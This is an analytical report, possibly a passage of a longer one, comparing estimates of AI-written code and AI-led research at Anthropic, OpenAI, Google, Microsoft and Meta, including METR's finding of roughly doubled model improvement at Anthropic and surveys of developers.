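Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This figure measures who directs the work. If a researcher chooses an experiment and has Claude write all the code for it, the share of code written by AI goes up, but Claude presumably hasn't led the work. That would explain how Claude could write around 90% of the code and lead only a quarter of the research.

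Anthropic's figure of 26% resembles Google DeepMind's figure of 11.9% for changelists made by autonomous agents, but the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic's figure covers research as well as code and includes work that people supervise. It also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may rate Claude too high or too low.

METR looked at whether all this had made Anthropic's models improve faster. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

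The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

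Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress roughly 60% faster. The full effect could be larger, because Anthropic was already using some AI during the earlier period.

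Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even so, METR is independent of Anthropic and took no payment for the work, so its estimate is better evidence of faster research than any share of code. The estimate also differs from that of Google DeepMind, which had found no significant acceleration in its own research a month earlier. Both could be right, since Anthropic had stronger coding models and may have changed how it works sooner.

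### OpenAI's 80%

At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that during December agentic tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", according to JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*. "Your code" seems to mean developers' code in general, so he probably wasn't reporting a measurement of OpenAI's codebase.

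Some reports nevertheless treated the 80% as OpenAI's own share. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* did so, but warned that the number could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines or played some part in 80% of the work. Earlier in April, Brockman had used the same figures, 20% and 80%, for a different measure, the proportion of typical engineering tasks that models could do. He seems to have been describing a sudden improvement in the tools, with the two figures as rough impressions of before and after.

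He also said it was "hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026), OpenAI still makes a person responsible for all the code it merges. Google has a similar policy.

Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used its coding agent, Codex, by July 2026, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web. Those employees include people such as lawyers, who may use Codex without writing any code for OpenAI's products.

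### Microsoft and Meta

In April 2025, on stage with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nadella estimated that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Taken literally, that includes old code as well as new. He probably meant recent code, because at a company as old as Microsoft, AI would have had to write an enormous amount in a short time to reach 20% of the total. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, has predicted that AI will write 95% of all code, not just Microsoft's, within five years.

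Meta's target is for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Semafor described this as Meta aiming for levels similar to Google's, but Meta could meet the target with very different shares of AI-generated code. Suppose all engineers produce the same amount of code. If 65% of them use AI for just over three-quarters of their code and the rest don't use it, the share is about 49%. If the 65% use AI for all their code and the rest use it for just under three-quarters, the share is about 91%. It could also be lower than 49% if "use AI for" includes code that engineers wrote themselves with some help from AI.

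### Developers in general

Surveys suggest most developers rely on AI less than Google does, but the surveys are based on respondents' guesses. The software company Sonar asked developers and their managers what share of the code they contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The 979 answers averaged 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Respondents expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

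Sonar's definition is broader than Google's because it includes code that AI only assisted. The survey also left out people who didn't use AI at work. Including them would lower the average to about 38% if they made up one in ten developers, as in DORA's 2025 survey. The average also counts each respondent equally, so someone who wrote 100 lines in a year affects it as much as someone who wrote 100,000.

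Managers gave higher estimates. In a survey for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 US technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. The respondents worked mostly at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering, and the definition of AI-generated code included code that AI had "significantly refactored", or reorganised.

Actual counts exist for some tools. In February, METR (2026) cited an estimate that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. This share is far below the survey averages, but it covers only one tool.

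### Why Google's figure might be lower or higher

Several differences between Google and younger companies could affect the comparison, though few have direct evidence behind them:

| Difference | Likely effect on Google's figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier date than Anthropic's 90% | Lower | Strong |
| Machine-generated files | Unclear | Anthropic's rule is known, Google's isn't |
| Limits on outside AI tools | Lower | Indirect |
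| Internal libraries and languages | Lower | Indirect |
| Old, very large codebase | Lower or higher | Indirect, and mixed |
| Strict review | Unclear | No measured effect on the share |

Much of the gap between the 75% figure from April and the 90% figure from September could be due to five months of progress. Google's share rose by about 25 points in the six months before Pichai's announcement. At that pace it would have passed 90% in August, though growth probably slowed as the share approached its ceiling.

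Differences in how the companies count machine-generated files could widen the gap instead. If conventional software produces 10% of Google's new lines and Google excludes them, its 75% would be 67.5% under Anthropic's rule.

Anthropic's engineers can use Claude Code freely, while most of Google's can't, and Google admitted in July that its own models needed to improve at agentic coding. Better tools might therefore raise Google's share of AI-generated code, but perhaps only a little, because engineers can rely heavily on any tool that is faster than coding by hand. A comparison of DeepMind teams with and without Claude would help show the size of the effect, but Google has not published one.

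Google's private libraries may be another obstacle, which would explain why the company trained models on its own codebase. Programming languages may matter too. Nadella said in 2025 that AI was doing better at Microsoft in Python than in C++, which Google also uses heavily. However, models have improved a lot since then.

The age of Google's codebase could raise or lower its share of AI-generated code. The codebase was already enormous before Anthropic existed, so an agent there has more code to search and more to break. The slowdown METR measured in 2025 was also among developers working on mature projects, although the trial had no newer projects for comparison. But old code needs more migrations, which AI handles well. AI made most of the edits in Google's move to 64-bit IDs, at a time when its share of all new code was much lower.

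Strict review slows human code as well as AI code, so it reduces the AI share only if reviewers reject AI code more often or engineers avoid agents because of it. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there, as it has at Google. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.
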